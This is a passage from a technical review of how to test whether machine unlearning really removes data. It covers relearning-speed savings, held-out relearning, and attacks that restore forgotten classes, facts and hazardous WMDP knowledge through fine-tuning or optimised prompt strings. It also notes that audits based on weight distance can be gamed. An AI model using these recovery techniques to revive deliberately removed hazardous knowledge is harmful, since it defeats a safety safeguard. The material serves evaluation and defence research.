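The original model in this case stores no copy of any forgotten example, but it relies on the shortcut only because those examples were in its training data. A model that still relied on the shortcut after unlearning would relearn the forgotten examples quickly, since the shortcut gives the right answer for them too. The retrained model would get them wrong and would have to unlearn the product first. This difference in relearning speed would be a real effect of the forget set, even though the weights never held anything like a memory of it.

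Lee and colleagues provide some of the strongest experimental evidence of residual influence. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until their outputs hardly differed. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

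They also trained a third model, with random starting weights, to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean at about the same speed as the model it copied, so the copying itself didn't cause the fast relearning. The formerly bilingual model differed from this third model only in its starting weights, which came from earlier training that included Korean. The pattern held at every learning rate they tried.

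The bilingual model had trained on two billion tokens (pieces of text) and the English-only model on one billion, so the extra training might explain part of its advantage. Lee and colleagues reduced this concern in a second experiment, which used multiplication and division as the material to forget. They trained both models for 1,000 steps and replaced the deleted problems with more English text. The model that had previously learned multiplication and division still relearned them faster than the other model learned them. Both experiments measured performance on held-out material, so they show that learning a skill left an effect, but not that the weights preserved any particular document or arithmetic problem.

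### Savings and the choice of comparison

Psychologists have studied fast relearning since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus described how material that seems forgotten takes less time to learn again than it took at first. They call the difference savings. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, recounts how later researchers used it to detect memories that tests of recall and recognition miss, and to qualify early reports of catastrophic forgetting in neural networks. As a fraction, savings are

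(r_never − r_again) / r_never

where r_again is the time to relearn the material and r_never is the time to learn matched material for the first time.

Ebbinghaus compared relearning with the original learning. This is a poor comparison for a neural network, because the original learning usually started from random weights and the network has gained general features since. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), networks that trained on ten tasks in succession needed less and less retraining on the old ones, but most of the new tasks also became easier to learn. Part of what looks like memory for an old task may therefore be a general improvement in learning.

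The comparisons available to a tester exclude different explanations:

| Compared with | Explanation excluded | Explanation still open |
|---|---|---|
| A network with random weights | The fine-tuning examples alone are enough to learn this fast | General features from the retain set |
| The retrained model | General features from the retain set | Side effects of the unlearning procedure |
| Matched material the same model never learned | The model learns everything unusually fast or slowly | The forgotten material was easier to begin with |

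Random weights are the weakest baseline, since almost any trained network learns faster than a randomly initialized one. But a trained network can be slower, even at relearning its earlier training data. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks relearned the higher-level rules of that data faster than randomly initialized networks learned them, but relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly because they first had to undo the suppression of those rules.

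Residual information is defined relative to the retrained model. For language models, a base model that never learned the target facts can serve as a similar reference. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) fine-tuned such base models on the text used for relearning and found no improvement on the target questions in any of three datasets. The text therefore could not have supplied the answers.

Comparing forgotten with never-learned material inside one model also helps control for any damage unlearning did to the network's general features, since that damage should slow learning of both. The two kinds of material must be equally hard to learn, however. Experimenters can arrange this by choosing at random what the model learns and forgets, or by swapping the materials' roles between runs.

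### Speech models that lost a first language

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used speech-to-text models to imitate children adopted into another country. They trained a model on German for 8,400 updates, then switched it to French. They were studying language learning, so they used no unlearning method. The model lost its German only because training continued on French.

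After training the model for 4,000 updates in French, the researchers connected its encoder, which processes sound, to the old German decoder, which writes the text. The model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript had fallen to 25.9%. It scored 25.4% when they shuffled the audio input, so it was making almost no use of the German sound. This shows that the old decoder could no longer use the encoder's output, but the encoder might still have contained information about German in a changed form.

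They then trained the model on German again and counted the steps until it reached 70% accuracy. It needed 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%). The French-only models correspond to retrained models, since they learned French without first learning German.

This result could also have come from a general benefit of learning two languages. To check, the researchers trained other models on English and then French. The models that had once learned German needed 12.8% fewer steps than the English-first models (interval 10.9 to 14.8%). Judging by the two percentages, starting with English saved less than 2% compared with French alone, so most of the advantage came from the earlier German training.

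Plantinga and colleagues also looked for the part of the network responsible. They swapped groups of encoder layers between the models that had learned German and the French-only models, briefly adapted the connections on French, and repeated the relearning test. Both models in each comparison had swapped layers, so both were disrupted. The gap between them was smallest when the first four of the encoder's twelve layers were swapped. They state in their abstract that the advantage disappeared, but elsewhere that the swap removed a significant fraction of it, which is the safer description. Either way, much of the advantage moved with the early layers, so it can't have come only from a favourable setting of the final ones.

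### Savings for single facts

A language contains so much shared structure that one cannot say exactly what the speech models kept. Zhou tested single invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each fact had one of three histories:

- In the learned history, the model trained on the fact itself.
- In the control history, it met Myrorak in a statement about something else and zoridium as the element of another invented name, but never the two together.
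- In the wrong-answer history, it learned that Myrorak's element was queltrium.

Each fact took every role in different runs, so differences in difficulty between facts cancelled out. Zhou then trained the models on about 3,000 new facts without repeating the old ones. From a checkpoint 100 steps into this training, the models relearned each fact from two new statements of it. Zhou measured the log-odds of the right answer,

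L = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is its probability among the eight possible answers. The gain is the rise in L from its value before relearning, averaged over measurements after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates.

The gain was 0.177 nats larger for learned facts than for control facts, which means relearning multiplied the odds of the right answer by a factor about 19% larger. The difference was positive in all three random seeds, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Familiarity with the names or the possible answers can't explain it, because the control history included both. Practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element doesn't seem to explain it either, since facts with a wrong-answer history gained 0.002 nats less than control facts. But having to overcome the wrong answer may have slowed relearning and hidden a benefit of practice.

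Zhou also converted the savings into training updates. Facts from a separate set that the model had never trained on took 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 0.9. Earlier learning saved about 0.69 of an update compared with the control history, or about 18% of that number. The advantage was largest after about two updates and nearly gone by the sixteenth, so a tester who first measured accuracy after a long epoch would have missed it.

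The experiment's main weakness is that forgetting was incomplete. Before relearning began, the log-odds of the right answer were 0.38 to 0.43 nats higher for learned facts than for control facts. Subtracting each history's starting value removes this head start from the gain, but the head start could still affect how fast the gain grows. Zhou estimated the savings for facts with no measured head start, and they remained positive in every seed. This estimate relies partly on extrapolation, since few facts may have had equal starting values.

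Still, the savings hardly tracked the visible forgetting. From step 50 to step 250 of the intervening training, they stayed at about 0.18 to 0.21 nats, while the lead in log-odds shrank and then partly recovered. This result comes from one model that forgot artificial facts through ordinary further training, so it may not apply to deliberate unlearning.

### An unlearned class against classes never learned

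Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, made a similar comparison with unlearning methods. They left five randomly chosen classes out of a model's training data and had the model unlearn a sixth class. An attacker then tried to tell whether a given class had been unlearned or had never been in the training data.

For each class, the attacker fine-tuned the model on a small share of the class's images and counted the iterations until accuracy on that class reached 75%. Because a single learning rate gave unstable results, the attacker averaged the counts over four rates. The attacker took a low average as a sign that the model had been trained on the class before. Xiao and colleagues repeated this for 50 random choices of classes. They scored the attack by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to unlearned and never-learned classes, so guessing scores 50%.

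The table also includes an attack that uses only the model's outputs. CIFAR-20 groups the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into twenty broad ones. SalUn concentrates unlearning on the weights that matter most for the forget set. Orthogonal unlearning and replay, Xiao and colleagues' own method, pushes the features of forgotten images away from their old values and then trains on the retain set.

| Method | Accuracy on the forgotten class, CIFAR-20 | Output attack, CIFAR-20 | Speed attack, CIFAR-20 | Speed attack, CIFAR-100 |
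|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.00% | 52.28% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
| Random labels | 0.00% | 50.00% | 95.52% | 82.47% |
| SalUn | 3.05% | 59.29% | 95.27% | 81.33% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.74% | 59.04% | 86.99% | 86.32% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00% | 61.57% | 71.03% | 60.22% |
| SCRUB | 1.64% | 50.42% | 68.75% | 61.57% |
| Orthogonal unlearning and replay | 0.00% | 52.45% | 52.28% | 50.68% |

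After unlearning with random labels, the output attack did no better than guessing on CIFAR-20, but the relearning speed attack identified the unlearned class 95.52% of the time. The model's general features can't explain this, because the attacker fine-tuned the same model on every class. The deleted classes weren't easier to learn either, since the speed attack did no better than guessing on retrained models, for which the deleted class was one of the classes they had not been trained on.

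The unlearning procedure may cause the difference. Random labels, SalUn and gradient ascent all train on images of the forgotten class to remove it, which could make the class easier to distinguish later. Fine-tuning on the retain set doesn't use those images, so its score of about 87% must come from the original training.

The attack also uses residual influence to get information about the forget set. An attacker who knows that a class relearns unusually fast can infer that it was once in the training data, which the retained images alone don't reveal. The attacker needs some images of the class to begin with and learns nothing about which other images the model trained on.

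Xiao and colleagues explain the result by where the unlearned models sit in the loss landscape. They plotted the loss around the models and found a low point nearby for the forgotten class, but not for classes the models had never learned. Fine-tuning reached that low point quickly. The models were near it because they had trained on the class, so their favourable starting position is not an explanation for fast relearning that is separate from that training.

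### Surplus features and missing ones

Dolgova and colleagues tested whether differences in features cause unlearned models to relearn differently from retrained ones. They removed 20 of CIFAR-100's classes, applied eight unlearning methods, and froze each model's features. They then trained a new final layer on the retain set plus half of the forget set, and measured accuracy on the whole forget set.

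For most methods, models whose features were further from those of retrained models also differed more from them in accuracy, in either direction. One method, influence unlearning, estimates the effect of the forgotten data and adjusts the weights to cancel it. Its models kept features close to the original model's and behaved like the original on this test, as expected if they retained most of what it had learned.

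To test whether the features were responsible, Dolgova and colleagues edited models unlearned by SalUn, removing features that the retrained models lacked and adding features that only the retrained models had. This moved the accuracy after relearning substantially closer to that of the retrained models. Removing the same features but adding random ones also moved it closer, but by less. SalUn's models therefore still had features they should have lost and lacked features that retraining would have given them.

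## Can forgotten data come back without being shown again?

A relearn-time test trains the model on the data it should have forgotten. The model can learn the data afresh, so the tester can judge only by the speed of recovery. In held-out relearning, the tester fine-tunes the model on part of the forget set, or only on data outside it, and measures accuracy on the forget-set examples not shown. If the fine-tuning data don't contain the answers but the model then gets them right, it can't simply have learned them during the test.

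This reasoning holds only if the shown and hidden parts don't overlap and the hidden part can't be inferred from the shown part. Near-duplicates, such as two crops of the same photograph, count as overlap. As an example of inference, if the shown part gives a man's age in 1990, a question about his year of birth isn't useful in the hidden part. Testers can easily miss such links, so they should also put a retrained model through the same fine-tuning. Anything the retrained model gains on the hidden part must come from the fine-tuning data or the retain set.

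With D_s as the shown part of the forget set and D_h as the hidden part, the condition for passing is

Acc( F(M_u, D_r ∪ D_s); D_h ) ≤ Acc( F(M_s, D_r ∪ D_s); D_h )

F is the fine-tuning procedure, M_u is the unlearned model, and M_s is the retrained model. D_s may be empty, in which case the tester fine-tunes on the retain set alone.

Held-out relearning is also useful for testing unlearning methods that aim to slow later fine-tuning. Slower fine-tuning lengthens the relearn time even if the information is still there, but a tester who keeps the answers out of the fine-tuning data can train for longer.

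### Photographs recovered from other photographs

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran this test on image classifiers small enough to retrain. They trained a ResNet-18, a common network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. The forget set was 500 of the 5,000 training images of airplanes. Each unlearning method then ran for 100 epochs at a tenth of the original learning rate. To test relearning, they fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images. They measured accuracy on forgotten images left out of fine-tuning, using the same images at every setting.

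The retrained model correctly labelled slightly less than half of the hidden images, and fine-tuning on the retain set alone, which contains no forgotten images, barely changed that. Several unlearning methods had brought accuracy down to about the same level. These included SCRUB, random relabelling, and circuit breakers, which push the activations for forgotten images away from their original values. After the same fine-tuning, models from these methods labelled nearly all the hidden images correctly.

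The retrained model is a slightly unequal control because it had already finished learning the retain set, so further training on that set was unlikely to change it much. Unlearning may have caused general damage that training on the retained images repairs, and this repair could raise the unlearned model's accuracy on hidden images even if it kept no information about them. However, repair alone should not raise accuracy far above what the retain set can teach, which is about 50% based on the retrained model. The rise to nearly 100% therefore points to information about the hidden images left in the weights.

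The pattern also appeared when the 500 images came from all ten classes, and on CIFAR-100. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, accuracy on the hidden images fell from 67.5% to 63.5% for the retrained model and rose from 85.7% to 93.4% for SCRUB. SCRUB's accuracy was already 18 points higher before relearning, so accuracy alone showed that it had forgotten too little. Fine-tuning widened the gap to 30 points.

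A simple membership inference attack did not predict the CIFAR-10 result. It identified training images with 51.6% accuracy for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained model, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why the forgotten images have to be unusual

Siddiqui and colleagues chose the 500 airplane images with the lowest published consistency scores, which indicate how typical an image is of its class. When they used the highest-scoring images instead, the retrained model labelled essentially all of them correctly before any relearning, because it had already learned to recognize typical airplanes from the other 4,500 airplane images.

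When the forgotten images are typical of their class, the test can't separate the models, because the retrained model's accuracy on them is already at the ceiling. An unlearned model can't exceed it, even if its weights still hold information about those images. A random forget set has nearly the same problem because most images in a class are typical. Experiments on example unlearning often choose the forget set at random, so if fine-tuning such a model shows no excess over the retrained model, that is very little evidence that the information is gone.

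Atypical images can reveal a difference between unlearned and retrained models because a model gets many of them right only if it has trained on those particular images. Showing a model some atypical images is also less likely to help it with the hidden ones. When the forget set came from all classes, the retrained model's accuracy on the hidden images did not rise as the researchers showed it more of the others. When all the images were airplanes, it rose slightly, presumably because odd airplanes still have something in common. Each unlearned model's results should therefore be compared with those of a retrained model shown the same number of images.

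The experiment shows only that several methods fail to remove what a model memorised about unusual images. A model gives ordinary images the same labels whether or not it was trained on them, so a test of label accuracy can't detect whether any other information about them remains after unlearning.

### How the retain set can bring them back

It may seem odd that pictures of frogs and trucks, along with other airplanes, should restore the labels of airplanes the model isn't shown. A simple quadratic loss suggests one way this could happen. Suppose the original model's weights minimise the loss on the retain set, and unlearning moves them by a vector δ. If H is the matrix of curvatures of the retain loss and η is the learning rate, then t steps of gradient descent on the retain set leave a displacement of

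δ_t = (I − ηH)^t δ

The displacement shrinks in every direction where the retain loss is curved. In a direction with ηλ = 0.01, where λ is the curvature, 300 steps remove about 95% of it. If unlearning suppressed the forgotten images by moving weights that retained images also depend on, training on the retained images moves those weights back, and the model again predicts the forgotten labels. A retrained model is already at its own minimum of the retain loss, so this training doesn't move it.

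This would also help explain why recovery after SCRUB was weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with CIFAR-10's test images, which the model had never trained on. The original weights don't minimise the loss on the test images, so training on those images moves the model back toward them less directly. The difference shrank as they added more forgotten images to the fine-tuning data. Part of the difference could also come from the amount of training, because CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so ten epochs on them take about a fifth as many steps as ten epochs on the retain set.

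If fine-tuning brings a model back towards its original weights, a model that unlearning has moved further away should recover less. Siddiqui and colleagues checked this with two measurements. One was the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights. The other was linear mode connectivity, for which they computed the accuracy of models along the line

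w(α) = (1 − α) w_original + α w_unlearned, for α from 0 to 1

Two models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high all along the line. If it collapses somewhere in between, a barrier separates them.

Forgotten data came back most easily after methods that had moved the weights only a short distance, and SCRUB's model had no barrier between it and the original. The retrained model had a barrier, although it had started from the same random weights as the original. Models from two more resistant methods, which both train on the retain set while penalising large weights, also had one. Distance predicted resistance better than the presence of a barrier did. A method designed to create a barrier created one, but it left the weights fairly close to the original and was less resistant than methods that moved them further.

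The researchers then designed methods based on distance. One adds random noise to every weight and fine-tunes on the retain set. The table compares this method with training on the retain set under an L2 penalty (weight decay). It shows accuracy on the hidden images before and after fine-tuning on the retain set alone.

| Method | Unlearning epochs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 10 | 94.50% | 99.28% |
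| Weight decay | 100 | 41.75% | 66.14% |
| Noise | 1 | 43.50% | 61.07% |
| Noise | 100 | 45.75% | 58.59% |

Even the noise method's models gained 13 to 18 points, while the retrained model gained almost nothing. Some of that gain may come from repairing general damage to the model, because after 100 epochs of unlearning, the noisy model's accuracy on ordinary test images also rose during relearning, from 86.0% to 89.6%. The methods most resistant to relearning had the lowest test accuracy overall.

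Distance from the original weights predicts recovery among these methods, but it doesn't measure how much information was removed. Reordering a network's hidden units together with their connections can move the weights far from where they were without changing the network's outputs or how it relearns. A developer who knew that auditors looked only at distance could pass their check without removing anything. The methods also need tuning to each network. One that directly maximises the distance resisted relearning on ResNet-18 but not on the larger ResNet-34 with the same settings.

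### Hidden facts in a language model

Deeb and Roger (2024) presented an earlier version of held-out relearning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Under their definition of removal, if a model has truly unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should not differ in any predictable way from those it would have had if the year had been 1949. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

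To test it, they had a model unlearn a set of independent facts, fine-tuned it on some of them, and asked about the rest. They used Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and four collections of multiple-choice questions:

- years in which major events of the twentieth century took place
- school and professional subjects from the benchmark MMLU, grouped so that one group would help little with another
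- hazardous knowledge from the benchmark WMDP, with related questions filtered out
- invented birth years for invented people, which the model first learned by fine-tuning

In each run, the attacker fine-tuned the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The unlearning methods had used plain statements of the facts rather than questions.

Deeb and Roger fine-tune the unlearned model and the original model in the same way, then divide the unlearned model's accuracy on the hidden questions by the original model's to get a recovery rate. For the three collections that the model had learned in its initial training, this rate was above 88% with every method that kept performance on other material within 5% of its original level. One method, RMU, disturbs the activations for text on the forgotten topic. Even when RMU was strong enough to bring accuracy on retained questions down to 25%,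 accuracy on the hidden years stayed high after fine-tuning.

The recovery rate somewhat exaggerates the recovery because it doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25% on average. If the original model scored 60%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%, and a reported rate of 88% would mean that most of the accuracy above chance (79%) had returned.

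For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for training on wrong answers and for gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on retained text. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, 35% is only a little above guessing, so the last two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They warn that tests on facts learned through fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from initial training.

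Fine-tuning on some facts can reveal others only if the model hides them in the same way. Deeb and Roger tried to prevent this by having a model hide particular people's birthdays while still giving other people's. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned by training only the second half, so the information was very likely still in the first. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, then returned to 83% after fine-tuning on the others. They concede that the test might not detect facts that were each hidden in a separate part of the network, so failing to recover facts is weaker evidence of removal than recovering them is of retention.

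### When the test teaches the answers

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model that had never learned the invented birthdays. Its best accuracy on the hidden ones was 31.2%, close to guessing, so training on the shown birthdays revealed little about the hidden ones. The other three collections have no such control, because retraining a modern language model without certain facts is computationally infeasible, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out. For these collections, the assumption that the shown facts don't reveal the hidden ones depends on how the researchers chose the questions.

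Fine-tuning a model on some questions can improve its accuracy on others even when it has no forgotten knowledge to recover. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* shows this with a multiple-choice version of TOFU, a popular benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. The experiment used Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, which therefore could not have known about these authors. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on other questions rose significantly. The paper attributes this to spurious correlations in the data. For instance, the right option might tend to be longer or more specific than the wrong ones, and a model could learn to pick it without knowing anything about the author. There are also ten questions about each author, so training on one can help with another unless the split keeps all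 of an author's questions together.

A tester who ran this experiment on an unlearned model without a control would have reported the rise as recovered knowledge. This objection partly applies to Deeb and Roger's three uncontrolled collections, which also use multiple-choice questions. Comparing with the original model doesn't remove the problem, because a trick for picking options would raise both models' scores and push their ratio towards 1. But such tricks would have to be very effective to explain a recovery rate of 88%.

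The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. The same paper cites Łucki and colleagues, who used RMU to remove knowledge of biological hazards from a model. Accuracy on the test questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, then rose to 62.4% after fine-tuning on only five examples from the retain set. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, and they give the model little chance to learn tricks for answering them. A large rise from so few examples is therefore hard to explain as new learning, whereas a rise after several hundred questions needs a control to rule out that explanation.

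The objection also applies to prompts. In one kind of attack, a program searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer again. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Specifying the right option for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the string has room, in principle, for the answers. But if the program optimises the string using only the unlearned model and fewer than ten questions, its only source for the other answers is the model.

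In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on all the test questions and then used it to optimise a string. The string raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Here the string could have carried answers, because the model used to find it had been trained on them.

Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment withstands the objection. If a model could learn the hidden photographs' labels from the retained ones, whether through a real resemblance or an accident of the dataset, the retrained model would have learned them too.

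### Loosely related text

Deeb and Roger showed that fine-tuning on some forgotten facts can bring back others. Later experiments tested how distant the fine-tuning data can be from the facts being recovered. In one from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, a model unlearned everything about ten TOFU authors by gradient ascent. The attacker fine-tuned it on questions and answers that left out one book by each author, then asked for those books. In another, a Llama-2 model unlearned Harry Potter text, and the attacker fine-tuned it on part of that text without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The models produced the missing titles and name, with success rates above 70% when the unlearning had been light. Recovery was harder after more unlearning steps. Additional relearning didn't always help, and on TOFU the success rate fell after about 40 relearning steps.

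The attack can also work without the forget set. The researchers trained a model to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then made it unlearn the excerpt. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4, and asked it to complete 15 passages. The scores below measure overlap with the true text from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.84.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on the facts |
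|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| KL minimisation | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 |

The researchers made sure the facts contained no text from the excerpt, so the wording of the passages must have come from the model.

The hazardous-knowledge experiment is less clear. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The original model scored 5.92, and the model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 6.2 after fine-tuning on public articles. A model that only recovered what it had lost should not score higher than the original. The articles may have added relevant knowledge, or the fine-tuning may have made the model less likely to refuse, since the original sometimes declined to answer in full.

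In a smaller experiment on why related text works, the researchers trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then had it unlearn the lists. After that, they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and checked whether it would continue with "Mark". With seven repetitions of the pair in the original training, the model produced "Mark" in 8% of trials after 7 fine-tuning steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. With three repetitions, the rate was only 23% after 17 steps, and with one, the model never produced "Mark". Unlearning had made both names improbable but left the link between them, so restoring the first name was enough to restore the second if the link was strong.

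Recovery depended heavily on the content of the fine-tuning text. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back in every trial, lists of women's names in 20% of trials, and gibberish in 9%.

### Topic or sentence form

The topic of the text may matter less for reviving forgotten material than these results suggest. BLUR, a benchmark for this kind of relearning, found more recovery with more relevant text. But Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that BLUR trained for one epoch on each text and the relevant texts were longer, so models trained on them received more updates. When the researchers gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the best result at any step, most of the advantage disappeared. On the Harry Potter task, even "Lorem ipsum" filler revived about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter did. Taking the best of many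 steps raises every score a little by chance, so a control model would need to be scored the same way.

They then separated topic from sentence form, using TOFU. The hidden questions asked for the full names of forgotten authors, for example the one born in Kuwait City on a given date. One fine-tuning set asked other things about the same authors. The other asked for full names in the same wording, but of authors whom the model had never unlearned. To measure the similarity of two sentences, the researchers counted the single-character edits d needed to turn one into the other:

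Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Here |s| is the length of a sentence in characters. The questions in the same form had an average similarity of 0.45 to the hidden ones, and those on the same topic averaged 0.23.

Fine-tuning on questions in the same form revived the names consistently better than fine-tuning on questions on the same topic, with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions in the same form revived names within a few updates, while questions on the same topic revived none even after long fine-tuning.

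The result is stronger because the comparison should have favoured topic. The same-topic set asked about an author's birthplace or job, and those questions contain the author's name, so the model saw the hidden answers, though attached to other questions. The same-form set contained none of the names. The result also withstands the objection about injected information, because questions about other authors can teach a model how to phrase an answer but not that the author from Kuwait City is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and the researchers counted only exact full names.

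A likely explanation is that unlearning had trained the model to stop answering a certain kind of question, and practice with that kind of question reversed that training. This would also explain Deeb and Roger's results, since their shown and hidden questions had the same form. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports a consistent finding, that models relearn from fewer examples when the fine-tuning data have the same format as the unlearning data. Yoon, Hong and colleagues used the idea as a defence by rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which reduced the recovery.

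A failed recovery attempt may therefore only mean that the tester chose the wrong text. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, likewise found that a model's vulnerability to relearning from the forgotten domain can differ substantially from its vulnerability to fine-tuning on other domains. Testing with several kinds of text is fairer than testing with one.

### Relearning a class with no data at all

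The most extreme design uses no real data for fine-tuning. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, work only with the unlearned classifier and the name of the forgotten class. They freeze the network up to the last hidden layer and retrain the final layer on random vectors, in four steps:

1. Draw random vectors of the same size as the network's features, and let the final layer assign each one to a class.
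2. For each retained class, keep the vectors assigned to it with the most confidence, labelled with that class.
3. Keep those assigned to it with the least confidence as well, but label them as the forgotten class.
4. Train the final layer on both groups, then measure accuracy on real test images.

The uncertain vectors don't have to resemble features of the forgotten class. Dehghani and colleagues prove that one training step on them raises the forgotten class's score relative to class j, on average over its real images, if

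μ_S · μ_E + r_j > 0

where μ_S is the mean of the uncertain vectors, μ_E is the mean of the real features of the forgotten class, and r_j is a correction term. It is enough for the two means to point in broadly similar directions. Nothing in the condition requires the network to have trained on the class, so a retrained model can satisfy it too.

The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on the forgotten class, averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each forgotten in turn. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an incompetent network on the forget set, and DELETE trains it to imitate a modified teacher. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the excess over the retrained model's accuracy in percentage points.

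| Model | Before | After | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00% | 32.72% | – |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.00% | 31.98% | −0.7 |
| Negative gradient with retain-set training | 0.01% | 23.07% | −9.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 33.18% | +0.5 |
| SalUn | 8.41% | 80.92% | +48.2 |
| DELETE | 0.00% | 95.19% | +62.5 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.13% | 96.24% | +63.5 |

The retrained model came to recognise about a third of the images of a class it had never been shown. Its accuracy on the other classes fell by less than three points, so it wasn't just applying the new label to everything. Dehghani and colleagues found that real images of a forgotten class tend to get low-confidence predictions. The method labels a low-confidence region as the forgotten class, so it may work partly by giving that label to any unfamiliar image. The random vectors contain no information about the class, but the choice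 of labels relies on the assumption that the class falls in a low-confidence region, which happens to be useful.

Given this baseline, the recovery to about 33% after SCRUB is not evidence of residual information. Recovery after DELETE and Bad Teacher is far above the baseline, so those models' features evidently still separate the forgotten class from the others.

Dehghani and colleagues summarise each result in a Relearning Score, the harmonic mean of the gain on the forgotten class and the share of retained accuracy preserved:

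RS = 2 R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f)

R_f is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class, and R_r is 1 minus any loss on the retained classes. With the average figures above, a model retrained without the forgotten class would score 0.49, so they also report the difference from that model's score and treat a positive difference as stronger evidence than a high score. Their main table lists the largest difference for any class, which makes the evidence for residual information look stronger than an average would. For fine-tuning on the retain set, that figure is +0.18, even though the average accuracy after relearning was slightly below the retrained model's.

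The method is less reliable when a model has forgotten several classes, because nothing links each random vector to a particular forgotten class. After DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes, the method recovered 0%, the same as for the retrained model. An attack that rebuilds the final layer from five real images per class recovered 39.0% from the same DELETE model and 8.2% from the retrained one.

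## How does a linear probe test for forgotten labels?

The attack that rebuilt DELETE's final layer from five real images per class left the earlier layers of the unlearned network unchanged. A linear probe works the same way, but usually with many more labelled images. Because the network's weights stay fixed, the probe can use only the information in the activations and the labelled examples.

### Fitting the probe

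After recording the frozen model's activations φ(x) at one layer for a set of labelled images, the tester fits the linear classifier by choosing a weight matrix A, with one row per label, and a vector of biases c to minimise

(1/n) Σ_i −log p(y_i | x_i) + λ‖A‖², where p(· | x) = softmax(Aφ(x) + c)

Here n is the number of labelled images and y_i is the label of image x_i. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and λ sets the penalty on large weights.

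The tester then fits a second probe to the retrained model, using the same images and settings. The first probe would be useless there because two networks rarely store the same feature in the same place. The excess over the retrained model is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's.

Researchers had already used probes to measure forgetting in continual learning, where a network trains on one task after another. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, describe a network with shared features and a separate final layer for each task. If the order of the features changed, every old final layer would fail, although the network would have lost no knowledge. They therefore measure forgetting of task a as

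T(W_a f_a(X_a), Y_a) − T(W_b f_b(X_a), Y_a)

f_a gives the features just after the network learned the task and f_b gives them at a later point. W_a and W_b are the best linear classifiers for each, and T is the accuracy on the task's images X_a with labels Y_a. When they trained a network on the large photo collection ImageNet and then on three smaller collections, its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell heavily, but its probe accuracy fell much less.

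Their measure compares the network with its earlier state instead of with a retrained model, which suits their goal of testing whether its features are still useful.

### Same outputs, different activations

The theorem by Yong and colleagues that two models can agree on every output and still differ inside has a short proof. The final layer computes its scores as Wφ(x), and there are usually directions in which the features can move without changing any score. If z₀ is a nonzero vector with Wz₀ = 0, one can define an unlearned model by

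φ_u(x) = φ_r(x) + z₀ for images in the forget set, and φ_u(x) = φ_r(x) for the rest

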